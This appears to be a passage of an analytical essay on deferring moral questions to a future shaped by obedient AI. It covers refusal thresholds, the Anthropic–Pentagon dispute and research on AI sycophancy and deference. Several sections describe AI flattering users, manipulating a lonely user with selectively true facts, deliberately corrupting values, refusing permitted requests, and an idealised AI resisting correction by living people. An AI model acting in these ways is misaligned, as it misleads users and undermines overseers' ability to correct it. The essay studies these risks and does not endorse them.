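Take *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.6, *d* = 0.1, *r* = 1, *c* = 0 and a wait of ten years. If *h* is 0.05, the options survive with a probability of about 0.60 and waiting is worth about 0.40, twice as much as deciding now. If *h* is 0.2, the probability of survival falls to about 0.11 and waiting is worth only about 0.15, so deciding now is better. If *h* is 0.05 but there is only an even chance that anyone reflects, waiting is worth about 0.25, slightly more than the 0.2 from deciding now.

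The table shows how far each number can move before a ten-year wait stops being worthwhile, with the others held at their starting values.

| Letter | What it stands for | Starting value | Waiting is better if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Premise 1: value of deciding now | 0.2 | below 0.40 |
| *q* | Premise 2: value reached after reflection | 0.6 | above 0.27 |
| *h* | Premise 3: yearly chance that options close | 0.05 | below 0.15 |
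| *c* | Premise 4: yearly cost of delay | 0 | below 0.02 |
| *r* | Premise 5: chance that reflection happens | 1 | above 0.33 |
| *d* | Value of the default outcome | 0.1 | above −0.40 |

Better judgment can't always make up for insecure options. If *h* is 0.2, *q* would have to exceed 1.03 to justify waiting, but the scale's maximum is 1. The default also matters, although no premise mentions it. If the default is a future full of suffering, worth −0.5, the value of waiting falls to about 0.16 even when *h* is only 0.05, which is the objection to moral option value expressed in numbers.

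A constant *h* may be too pessimistic, since people could spend the early years making the world safer. If *h* starts at 0.2 and falls by 30% each year, the options have a probability of about 0.50 of surviving the decade, and waiting is worth about 0.35. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of AI labs that pause for safety research. A month's pause is worthwhile when it reduces later danger by more than the danger the lab faces during that month. Because the danger shrinks as the lab learns, a pause of *δ* months exposes the lab to only as much danger as (1 − e^(−*mδ*))/*m* months at the initial rate, where *m* measures how quickly the lab learns. If *m* is 0.05, a two-year pause carries as much danger as about 14 months at the initial rate.

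*q* is also fixed in the model, though longer reflection might improve it. If it does, and delay is otherwise harmless, people should stop once the yearly percentage gain in *q* − *d* falls to about *h*. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) has a matching rule for superintelligence. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. Very long reflections therefore need extraordinary security. With the other numbers at their starting values, the 10,000-year reflection that MacAskill once pictured would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of the options closing were below about 1 in 6,200.

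## Value judgments already made in building an obedient AI

Proponents of waiting assume that developers can build obedient AI now and leave value questions open. Critics answer that developers settle some of those questions while building it. Developers have to choose whom the AI obeys, what counts as that person's intent and which requests the AI refuses. They can't choose neutrally, because each option fits some moral views better than others. The AI can't help them think through these choices, because they have to make them before it exists. If the critics are right, people will already be living with answers to some value questions when they start to deliberate.

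The claim about neutrality is the most open to doubt. Nearly every moral view condemns poisoning a city's water supply, so a developer who makes an AI refuse to help with that is hardly taking sides. Only choices on which thoughtful people disagree would support the critique.

### Loading the values later

Some engineers hope to solve the technical problem of alignment in a way that lets people "load" whatever values they like afterwards. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) calls this the "simple thesis" and notes that people who accept it sometimes infer that they can leave the philosophy until later.

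Gabriel doubts the thesis because a method of building AI may suit some moral theories better than others. His main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This resembles act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. It fits less well with rights, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would produce more happiness.

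Suppose a medical AI gets one point for each person it saves and loses one for each person it kills. It can gain four points by killing one person and using the organs to save five others. If its developers raise the penalty for killing to ten points, it will leave that person alone, but killing is still not forbidden, and the AI will kill one person to save eleven.

Gabriel presented this only as a possibility, and he wrote before developers began training language models on documents like *Claude's Constitution*, which can state a prohibition in words. The bias towards utilitarianism is less obvious in such models, but his more general conclusion doesn't depend on that bias. He thinks making AI compatible with many values is a good aim, but one that developers may have to pursue deliberately.

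Building an AI that learns values from human behaviour also requires value judgments. Someone has to decide whose behaviour it should learn from, and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel.

### When a company and its customer disagree

Christiano and Dai came upon the question of whom an AI obeys while discussing how to train one. Christiano usually imagined the training being overseen by someone like a Google engineer, and the user being someone like a visitor to Google's website. The engineer would train the AI to work out how to be corrigible to "the Google customer Alice". Christiano expected the result to be imperfect because the engineers' motives would be imperfect, as with other technologies.

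Dai asked what would happen if Alice requested the AI's source code, or instructions for hacking into a bank. The AI would presumably refuse both. He first suggested calling this "limited corrigibility", but then wondered whether "corrigibility" made sense here. Researchers had originally used "corrigible" for an AI that lets its operators modify it or shut it down, and Google would not let Alice do either. Dai thought it would be clearer to call the AI helpful as far as Google's policies allow.

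The two refusals have different justifications. Refusing to reveal the source code would mainly protect Google, while refusing to help with the hacking would protect the bank and its depositors. A company policy can include both kinds of rule, and Alice may not be able to tell which kind applies to her request. If she asks whether a rival's product would suit her better, an AI that serves Alice should answer frankly, while one that serves Google might change the subject. In such a case, developers who call the AI obedient have to say whom it obeys.

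### Anthropic and the US military

Similar conflicts arise when the customer is a state. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of one such conflict in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, had been using special versions of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

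In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Defense One (2026) reported that the department's January 2026 strategy extended the demand to all its AI contracts, requiring "any lawful use" wording within 180 days. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

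Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a mainly moral reason for one exception and a mainly technical reason for the other. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but he considered current AI too unreliable to power them and had offered to help the department improve it.

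The department said it had no plans for either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement, Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, later wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to the news site MeriTalk. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei accepted that operational decisions belonged to the military and said his exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

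Hegseth carried out his threat under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the result. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though she said the department was free to choose its suppliers. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that the majority took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) that she didn't think the law's idea of a supply chain risk covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

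On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

Both sides' terms involved value judgments. "All lawful uses" makes current law the moral standard, including any gaps legislators haven't closed. Anthropic's terms put a private company's judgment above that of an elected government on two subjects. The Americans whose records an AI might search are third parties under either contract.

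Anthropic had put the two limits only in its contract. Lin found that the company couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. Developers can also build limits into the AI itself. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. So a developer can restrict an AI's use by contract while the AI itself remains obedient, and an AI can also refuse requests that neither the developer nor the customer meant it to refuse.

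### Stated wishes and considered wishes

Even when an AI serves only one person, its developers have to decide which of that person's wishes count. For example, a man who has told his AI that he wants to quit smoking might ask it to order cigarettes. Gabriel compares six things an AI could align with.

| The AI follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| His instructions | Order them |
| His expressed intentions | Order them, since it hasn't misunderstood him |
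| His revealed preferences, meaning those his behaviour shows | Order them before he asks, because he has bought them every week for years |
| The preferences he would have if he were rational and informed | Decide whether that man would smoke |
| His interests | Refuse, or suggest nicotine patches |
| Moral values, as he or his society defines them | Act on a view about how far to protect people from themselves |

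Read literally, Christiano's definition of alignment describes the AI that follows the man's intentions. But Christiano said he had idealised wants in mind, which are closer to what the man would want if he were rational and informed. Gabriel points out that an AI that follows such wants has to correct the preferences it observes, so it needs a standard for correcting them. The AI can't get one from the man's purchases, because someone who enjoys smoking and someone who hates being addicted could both make them. And a person who reasons well and knows all the facts may still want to hurt a neighbour.

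Following revealed preferences also has moral consequences, though it seems more modest. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. An AI that divided help according to what people seemed to want would then give less to those who had grown used to having little.

### Harm to those the AI doesn't serve

Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi (2021) note in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical discussion of alignment is about one person with one AI. That leaves out everyone else the AI's work affects. In *Aligned with Whom?*, the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit therefore distinguish an AI system's direct goals from its social goals.

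Suppose a farmer asks an AI to design a shed that holds twice as many hens. The AI could produce the design without comment, as it would for a shed to store cabbages. It could produce the design and mention research on how crowding affects hens, which treats their suffering as something the farmer should consider. Or it could refuse, which gives the hens' welfare more weight than the farmer's wishes. Each response fits some views about animals and conflicts with others, even though supporters of deferral want to leave open which creatures to care about.

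A commenter in an online discussion of obedient AI gave a commercial reason why developers will tend to favour the customer. People buy AI services to pursue their own goals, and few would rent a model that worked on whatever was best for humanity instead. A developer that follows demand will probably build a model that produces the design, perhaps with a comment. This may be a sensible default, but it gives little weight to the hens until somebody changes it.

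### How much evidence justifies a refusal

An AI often can't tell why someone is making a request. A person who asks which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed is probably a careful parent but might be planning to hurt someone. Let *p* be the probability of a harmful purpose, *H* the cost of helping with it, and *C* the cost of turning away an innocent person. Refusing is better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

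If a developer thinks that helping a poisoner is 99 times as bad as turning away a parent, the AI should refuse when more than 1 in 100 people who ask are poisoners. If the developer thinks it is 999 times as bad, the AI should refuse when more than 1 in 1,000 are. If 1 in 500 are poisoners, the AI answers under the lower ratio and refuses under the higher one. Two developers who agree about every fact can therefore build AIs that behave differently.

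The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. A company deciding whether an AI is safe enough to release has to make a similar value judgment.

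Some philosophers objected that scientists only need to report how probable a hypothesis is, and can leave others to decide what to do about it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Tobias Henschen (2021) thinks that Rudner's later defenders haven't refuted the objection about reporting probabilities, which he credits to Richard Jeffrey, or Isaac Levi's complaint that the argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act.

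The objection has some force when an AI gives advice. The AI can tell a fruit grower that there is a 30% chance of frost and let her decide whether to cover the trees. But when someone asks about toxic gas, the AI has to answer or refuse, and both are actions. Even if Jeffrey and Levi are right about science, developers still have to set the threshold for refusing.

### Answering a question about ethics

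Obedient AI is supposed to help people reflect, so it especially matters which arguments it gives them. Suppose a woman asks whether the fact that a child would be happy gives her a moral reason to have one. Her question is a version of the dispute in population ethics that supporters of deferral want to postpone. The AI could start with the view that an extra happy life makes the world better, or with the view that nobody is worse off for never having existed.

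The AI could give both views equal space, but it would still have to decide whether to include religious duties, the effect on the climate, or the view that coming into existence is always a harm. Developers will get different lists of arguments depending on whether they choose them by how many philosophers accept them, how many people worldwide believe them, or how strong the developers themselves find them. If the AI declines to discuss the matter, it can't help people answer the questions that were postponed.

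The Pentagon's January strategy shows how hard it is to avoid this choice by demanding objectivity. According to Defense One, it rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". That standard can work for a question about a missile's range, but to apply it to the woman's question, someone would first have to decide which selections of arguments count as ideological.

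An AI can reduce the problem by saying how it chose the arguments and offering others. This helps people who follow up, but many will read only the first answer.

### Whether a model's own welfare matters

Anthropic and Microsoft disagree about whether AI itself might deserve moral concern. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) explains that the ban covers only extreme cases, so users may still get frustrated, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic leaves the moral status of its models open, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems aren't conscious and don't suffer.

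He later called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous", as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). He thinks models will become very hard to control if developers tell them in training that their welfare matters. If he is right, Anthropic's caution could weaken the human oversight that deferral depends on. But a developer who follows him may be training beings to disregard their own pain if he is wrong about suffering.

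Part of this conflict is avoidable. A company can ban users from treating its models cruelly without teaching the models anything about their own welfare, and Suleyman's argument about training wouldn't count against such a ban. But developers also have to decide how a model should answer when someone asks whether it suffers. Answering "no" fits Suleyman's view, while "nobody knows" is close to Anthropic's.

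Training a model to give either answer also makes the question harder to investigate later. Researchers learn little from a model's denials that it suffers if developers trained it to deny suffering, and just as little from its complaints if developers trained it to regard its welfare as important.

### How much can still wait

Supporters of deferral can accept that developers make value judgments and still think the strategy worthwhile. Many of these judgments are thin, meaning that people with very different moral views can accept them. Others are procedural, like a chair's choice of who speaks first at a meeting, which doesn't decide the motion. Developers can also reverse many of their judgments, for example by changing what an AI refuses.

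Gabriel partly supports this reply. He thinks the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to identify the true moral theory. He also distinguishes the minimalist aim of tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from the maximalist aim of finding the best scheme. Deferral means pursuing the minimalist aim now and the maximalist one later. Gabriel warns that a safe and reliable AI could still be a long way from what is best. Supporters of deferral would agree, since they plan to reflect for that reason.

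The reply works well for the largest questions. Google can decide what Alice may ask for without deciding how to divide the galaxy, and Anthropic can refuse to let its models control weapons without a theory of population ethics. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was explicitly provisional, since Amodei expected to reconsider if the technology became reliable. The critique applies at least as strongly to building an AI that acts on a complete moral theory. Its developers would have to choose the theory, and they would also need a rule about whom the AI should obey while people were still correcting it. One critic of obedient AI concludes instead that nobody should build powerful AI until moral philosophy has advanced much further. That would avoid these choices, but a long delay would have its own drawbacks.

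The reply is weaker on the question of who counts. A procedure can be fair to its participants, but someone has to decide who participates and whose interests they must respect. Reformers can bring more people into the process, but the hens can't take part, and the disagreement is about whether their suffering matters.

Reversibility isn't always a neutral test either. It seems to favour keeping Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, because Anthropic could lift the ban at any time, whereas a government that had used AI to track its opponents might be hard to vote out. But the Pentagon can answer that a country can't reverse a lost war, and that a restricted model might contribute to losing one. People have to judge how likely each of these permanent losses is, and how bad it would be, to decide which to guard against.

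Rudner thought scientists could become more objective by stating precisely which value judgments they were making. Developers could do the same by publishing whom their AI obeys, how they set its thresholds for refusal and how it selects moral arguments. Later generations would then know which choices to revisit. Publishing would help less with the selection of arguments. A developer can replace the AI's answer about having children within a month, but the woman who asked may have made her decision by then. If millions of people learn about ethics from the same AI, its earlier answers will also have influenced whether they think its selection was fair.

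## Whether people's values stay sound when AI gives them new powers

Later generations can correct a developer's choice of moral arguments only if their own judgment is still good. The same is true of every postponed question, because the people who finally answer it will have lived with powerful AI for years. In two posts in 2018, Wei Dai argued that even an AI that sincerely tries to help people could damage their values. He attributed this danger to what he called human safety problems, which are ways in which people's judgment or values fail under unfamiliar power, options or arguments, much as an AI system can fail outside its training conditions. Dai thought AI designers shouldn't start by assuming that humans are safe.

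### How machine learning fails on unfamiliar inputs

A distributional shift is a change from the conditions in which a system, or a person's values, developed. Suppose engineers train a program to recognise cows using photos of cows in meadows. It may learn to look for grass and then miss a cow on a beach. The link between grass and cows held only in the training photos, so it is a spurious correlation, which *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) lists as one of three main causes of shift. Such systems can be overconfident as well as wrong, according to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024).

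An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen to make a system fail. A simple program might score a photo by multiplying each of its 150,000 colour values by a weight and adding up the results. The colour values run from 0 to 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Few people would notice if every colour value changed by 0.01. If the changes are randomly positive or negative, they mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04. If an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, every change raises the score, and together they raise it by 15. A system can therefore be very unlikely to fail by accident and still fail easily when someone searches for its errors.

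### How a helpful AI could do harm

Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of these problems, and his examples don't require a malicious AI. AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. For example, someone whose moral experience comes from dealing with neighbours and colleagues might find that she can create a million digital people in a single morning. AI might also offer options that part of her can't resist, such as far stronger versions of today's video games and social media. Or she might ask what she owes future generations and get a wrong but extremely persuasive argument from an AI that is honestly trying to help.

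An AI could search for such failures without anyone intending it. To learn what a user likes, it might try many options and keep those she responds to most strongly, which is close to what the attacker does with the photo. Dai accepted that new addictions would appear without AI, but he expected AI to produce them faster than people learned to handle them.

### The game with living creatures in it

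One commenter trusted instinct more than reflection, arguing that a grand theory of society might imply that killing a whole class of people would bring a golden age, and that a gut feeling that this is wrong would then be the safety check. Dai replied that gut feelings developed in a narrow range of situations and can't be trusted outside it. As an example, he asked whether someone playing a game on a very powerful computer may shut it down after discovering that it has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures.

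Shutting down the game looks like killing the creatures in it. Saving it first seems better, perhaps as if the creatures were only asleep. But Dai then supposed that the player never plans to load the file again. The file is the same whether or not she will open it, so if one case is sleep and the other is death, the only difference is her plans. In another version, she can't save the game, but she knows the number that generated its random events and could use it to recreate the same creatures by running the game again. If writing that number on paper keeps them safe, it's hard to say what they would lose if she threw the paper away, since the number would still exist.

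Dai also asked about two copies of the game, with identical creatures, running on one computer. Deleting one copy halves the number of happy experiences if each copy counts, but loses nothing of value if only distinct lives count. Human instincts about death developed when everyone had one body and no backup, so people may react quite differently to "removing a duplicate file" and "killing a million people", though both phrases could describe the same act.

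Leaving the game running for ever doesn't settle the matter either. Dai pointed out that if shutting it down is permissible, the player might be wasting resources that could create more value elsewhere. If the creatures are suffering, she is also prolonging it. Someone who wants to defer the question would probably save the game and pause it, which is the easiest choice to reverse. That works only if the game can be saved, and it assumes that a long pause does the creatures no harm.

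### Can people tell when they are out of their depth?

Rohin Shah thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick value judgments to be horribly wrong in unfamiliar environments. But people can also reason explicitly and have some idea of what they know, which should help them notice when a case is unfamiliar. The player can notice that her instincts about the game conflict, whereas the cow program may give a confident answer about the beach.

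Dai agreed that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and friendly discussion, though perhaps only for the few people who are best at it. But he thought it often goes wrong in the shorter run, and that a persuasive bad argument is the equivalent of an adversarial example for reasoning. He had come to see instinct and reasoning as checks on each other, because people feel confused when the two disagree. The check fails if both err in the same direction, or if people are so confident in one that they override the other. Dai suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases of people exploiting such failures in others. Shah agreed, on balance, that persuasive bad arguments of this kind probably exist. But he saw a difference, because explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in, while image classifiers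 fail on pictures very close to those they were trained on.

Shah's safeguard depends on people noticing that they don't know something, and an AI's answer can interfere with that. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and always let people decline to answer. They deliberately used a model that got almost all of these questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 points to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Money helped only a little. When people could win or lose ten cents on each answer, with a reminder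 before every question, they declined 41% of the time without AI and 8% with it.

Some of this trust was reasonable, since the participants couldn't have known that the model was bad at film details. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises similar results from Shaw and Nave, who tested 1,372 people on puzzles that tempt them into a quick wrong answer. Good AI advice improved people's scores, and faulty advice pushed scores below those of people without AI. Consulting the AI made people more confident even when it led them to wrong answers. Neither set of experiments was about values, but both suggest that people can stop feeling unsure just when they need to. Somebody can show people the right answer to a film question afterwards, but nobody can do that for the player who has deleted a copy of the game.

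### Can values be wrong by their own standard?

Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He doubted that the analogy added much, because the details and possible remedies seemed quite different from those for software. Engineers can correct a classifier on thousands of adversarial examples, which they can't do with a person, but people have other remedies, such as waiting a week, asking a friend or voting for a law.

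The analogy made Dai distrust people more. He had thought of human failures as something like software bugs, which appear in rare cases. He now suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and often behave badly outside it.

Another commenter asked what "bad" could mean here. A program that labels a picture of a cow "horse" is wrong because the picture shows a cow. Unless there is an objective moral truth, a person's values have nothing comparable to match, so it's unclear how they could be mistaken. The commenter also expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, and thought that an argument that changed this would change their beliefs about the situations rather than their values.

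Dai had no formal answer, but he thought some values were more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child about familiar situations, or can defend with deep philosophical reasons, has a better claim to be their real value than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. He thought random verdicts about alien situations were more like the value caused by the cosmic ray, and that it would be wrong for an AI to treat them as what people really want and maximise them. He partly accepted the point about indifference, suggesting that values may apply to people's mental models of the world, so people can't evaluate a situation that is too strange for them to model.

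A third participant argued that if people can never identify the situations in which their values fail, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, they are already immune. But people may identify such a situation too late. A gambler may understand on Monday what he couldn't see on Saturday night, after he has lost the money. One could say that a person's values have failed when she would reject her judgment after reflecting in conditions she trusts. That test works well for gambling but less well for an influence that also changes which conditions she trusts, because she may look back and approve of her judgment.

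### Flattering AI and ordinary quarrels

Researchers can't yet test people who have the powers Dai imagined, but they have studied a milder effect of AI trained to please people. When developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, they reward it for saying what people like to hear, which includes agreement.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts by people who had asked an online forum whether they were in the wrong and been told that they were. On average the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Those with a flattering AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those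 with an unflattering one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The differences were larger, up to 62% and 28%, when people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel. In messages to the other person, 50% of the flattered participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

For the conversations about real quarrels, however, the team told the flattering AI to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the unflattering AI to treat them as the opposite. These instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler. The team acknowledged that it had no neutral comparison, and explained that people often took neutral replies as approval.

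Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared flattering AI with a neutral version. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. A three-week trial with 1,364 people found no detectable effect on intellectual humility, but users of flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). These results suggest that flattery does less harm when the alternative is a balanced AI than when it is a critical one. They don't refute the earlier results, because blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise. When 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the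 flattering one.

### Handing over moral verdicts

Experiments can't show how often people rely on AI for moral judgment in daily life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude rate the conversations, and they checked its ratings against human ones on a test set. One scale measured how far users handed over their value judgments. Cases were severe when users systematically let the AI decide moral questions, with remarks like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

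Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 2,100 conversations according to Anthropic. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases daily. In moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without helping users work out what they valued in a relationship.

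Sharma and colleagues found no demonstrable case in this sample of a user's value judgments becoming distorted. They could have detected one only if the user had recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with more potential for harm got better ratings than average. Ratings generally fell when users seemed to have acted on what Claude told them, but people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them remained satisfied. That exception is the most worrying result for deferral, which relies on people eventually noticing their mistakes.

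This is still far from Dai's scenario. The users were dealing with partners, relatives and colleagues, which people have had plenty of practice doing, and the experiments measured small changes over minutes or weeks. They support the claim that AI can weaken people's judgment while trying to please them, but they provide little evidence about whether a person with vast new powers would make far worse decisions. The flattery experiments also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Anthropic reports that flattery has declined over successive generations of its own models. But small changes can accumulate. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* describes how, if AI alters people's preferences and developers train the next model on the altered preferences, the shift can deepen with each round.

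### Protecting people's judgment

Dai's most ambitious remedy would make the AI's ultimate goal whatever a group of idealised humans would conclude after reflection. Like the person in Christiano's 2012 proposal, these humans would live in a simulation, safe from outside manipulation. The setting would be familiar and supportive, and they would meet strange experiences only when they were ready. Dai suggested that designers give the AI a hint that, until the group's conclusions could be computed, it could serve this goal by learning from actual humans. If those humans later became corrupted, a more powerful AI could stop relying on them and work out the idealised group's conclusions directly.

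Shah worried that sheltered people would judge badly. He cited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who reportedly thought waterboarding acceptable until he underwent it. Christiano answered that idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views, and Shah withdrew the objection. A bigger difficulty for deferral is that Dai's AI would have to resist living people who tried to change its goal, in case they were already corrupted. It would no longer obey them, and nobody could correct the mistake if its designers had modelled the idealised group badly.

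Slower exposure to new powers would leave living people in charge. Shah imagined gradually widening what AI does, with long deliberation before anyone approved a step with large effects. The AI would learn when to ask, as employees learn which decisions to take to a manager. Dai objected that asking can do damage. An AI that asks whether to build an irresistible form of entertainment, for instance, has to describe it to someone who may then want it. It would need to break the choice into smaller questions that a person could safely handle. The AI might corrupt the person it was consulting if it wasn't cautious enough, or never act if it was too cautious.

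Cautious users could also fall behind bolder ones. Shah hoped that people would agree on limits early, since it is easier to give up a power before having it. Dai asked whether the same reasoning would once have predicted an agreement not to develop AI.

Christiano put more weight on research and institutions. He suggested studying which pressures corrupt people's values, building AI that is better at helping people clarify what they want, and changing the default settings of products that might manipulate their users. He expected AI to do most of this research eventually, but thought a lot of damage could happen first. Few researchers have taken up the subject under Dai's name for it. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page is a stub that lists seven posts, four of them by Dai.

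AI could also help people notice when they are in an unfamiliar situation. If the player asked it to close the game to free memory, it could tell her that the game seems to contain sentient creatures and that her instincts about death may not apply to them. The timing of such a warning probably matters. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people rarely said "I don't know" even when the AI's answer appeared unrequested, so a warning might work better before any recommendation than after it, though they didn't test this. Developers would also need a reason to include these warnings. Most users in the choice experiment preferred the AI that agreed with them, and a company whose AI stops to ask about the creatures may lose customers to one whose AI just closes the game.

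## Telling help from manipulation when AI influences moral judgment

An AI that warns the player about the creatures in her game is trying to change her mind. Supporters of deferral want AI to do this, because reflection achieves little if nobody changes their mind. But they don't want AI to manipulate people into an answer. Anyone who takes an AI's advice on a postponed question therefore needs a way to tell help from manipulation.

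### One conversation about meat, told three ways

Suppose a woman who eats meat asks an AI whether she should stop.

In one version of the conversation, the AI describes how farms keep pigs and what researchers know about pigs' capacity to suffer. It explains the argument that pain matters whoever feels it, and the best objections to it. The user compares the argument with what she already believes about cruelty to dogs, finds no good reason to treat pigs differently, and gives up meat. The AI has persuaded her with reasons, and she could now defend her view to a friend without mentioning the AI.

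In another version, the AI says she should stop, and she does so because its advice is usually sound. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) calls this deference, which means treating a trusted adviser's word as a reason to believe something. Nobody finds it strange to defer to physicists about the states of matter. It seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so, partly because the believer gains no moral understanding. Deference can also be partial. The woman might find the argument fairly good but be convinced only once the AI endorses it.

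In a third version, the AI has learned that she is lonely and adores her dog. It waits until late at night, describes the worst farm in the country without mentioning that others are better, and asks her to picture her dog in one of the crates. She gives up meat. Every sentence the AI wrote may have been true, but this is still manipulation, which works by deceiving people or by bypassing their ability to reason. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) lists both among the main worries about AI influence.

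A questionnaire about people's attitudes can show that they changed their minds after talking to an AI, but not whether they weighed reasons, deferred to it or were tricked. For example, Karakaş and Jaeger (2025), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, questioned 101 people before and after a brief conversation with ChatGPT. Afterwards, participants were less committed to eating meat and less convinced that it is necessary and natural, but no less convinced that it is normal or nice.

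Whether an influence counts as help or manipulation can also depend on the answer to the moral question itself. If the AI shows the woman a video from a slaughterhouse, someone who thinks animal suffering matters may say it helps her grasp a relevant fact. Someone who thinks it doesn't matter may say the video exploits her disgust. They agree about what the AI did but not about whether it gave her a reason. People who have postponed the question of which creatures matter morally can't use its answer to decide which influences are fair.

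### Why attack may be easier than defence

Besides the accidental harm a helpful AI might do, Wei Dai wrote in 2018 about AI that deliberately corrupts people's values to benefit its owner. He expected attackers to have the advantage because they can measure success just by checking whether the target has accepted the new values or started acting in ways that benefit the attacker. An AI can practise against a test like that and keep whatever works.

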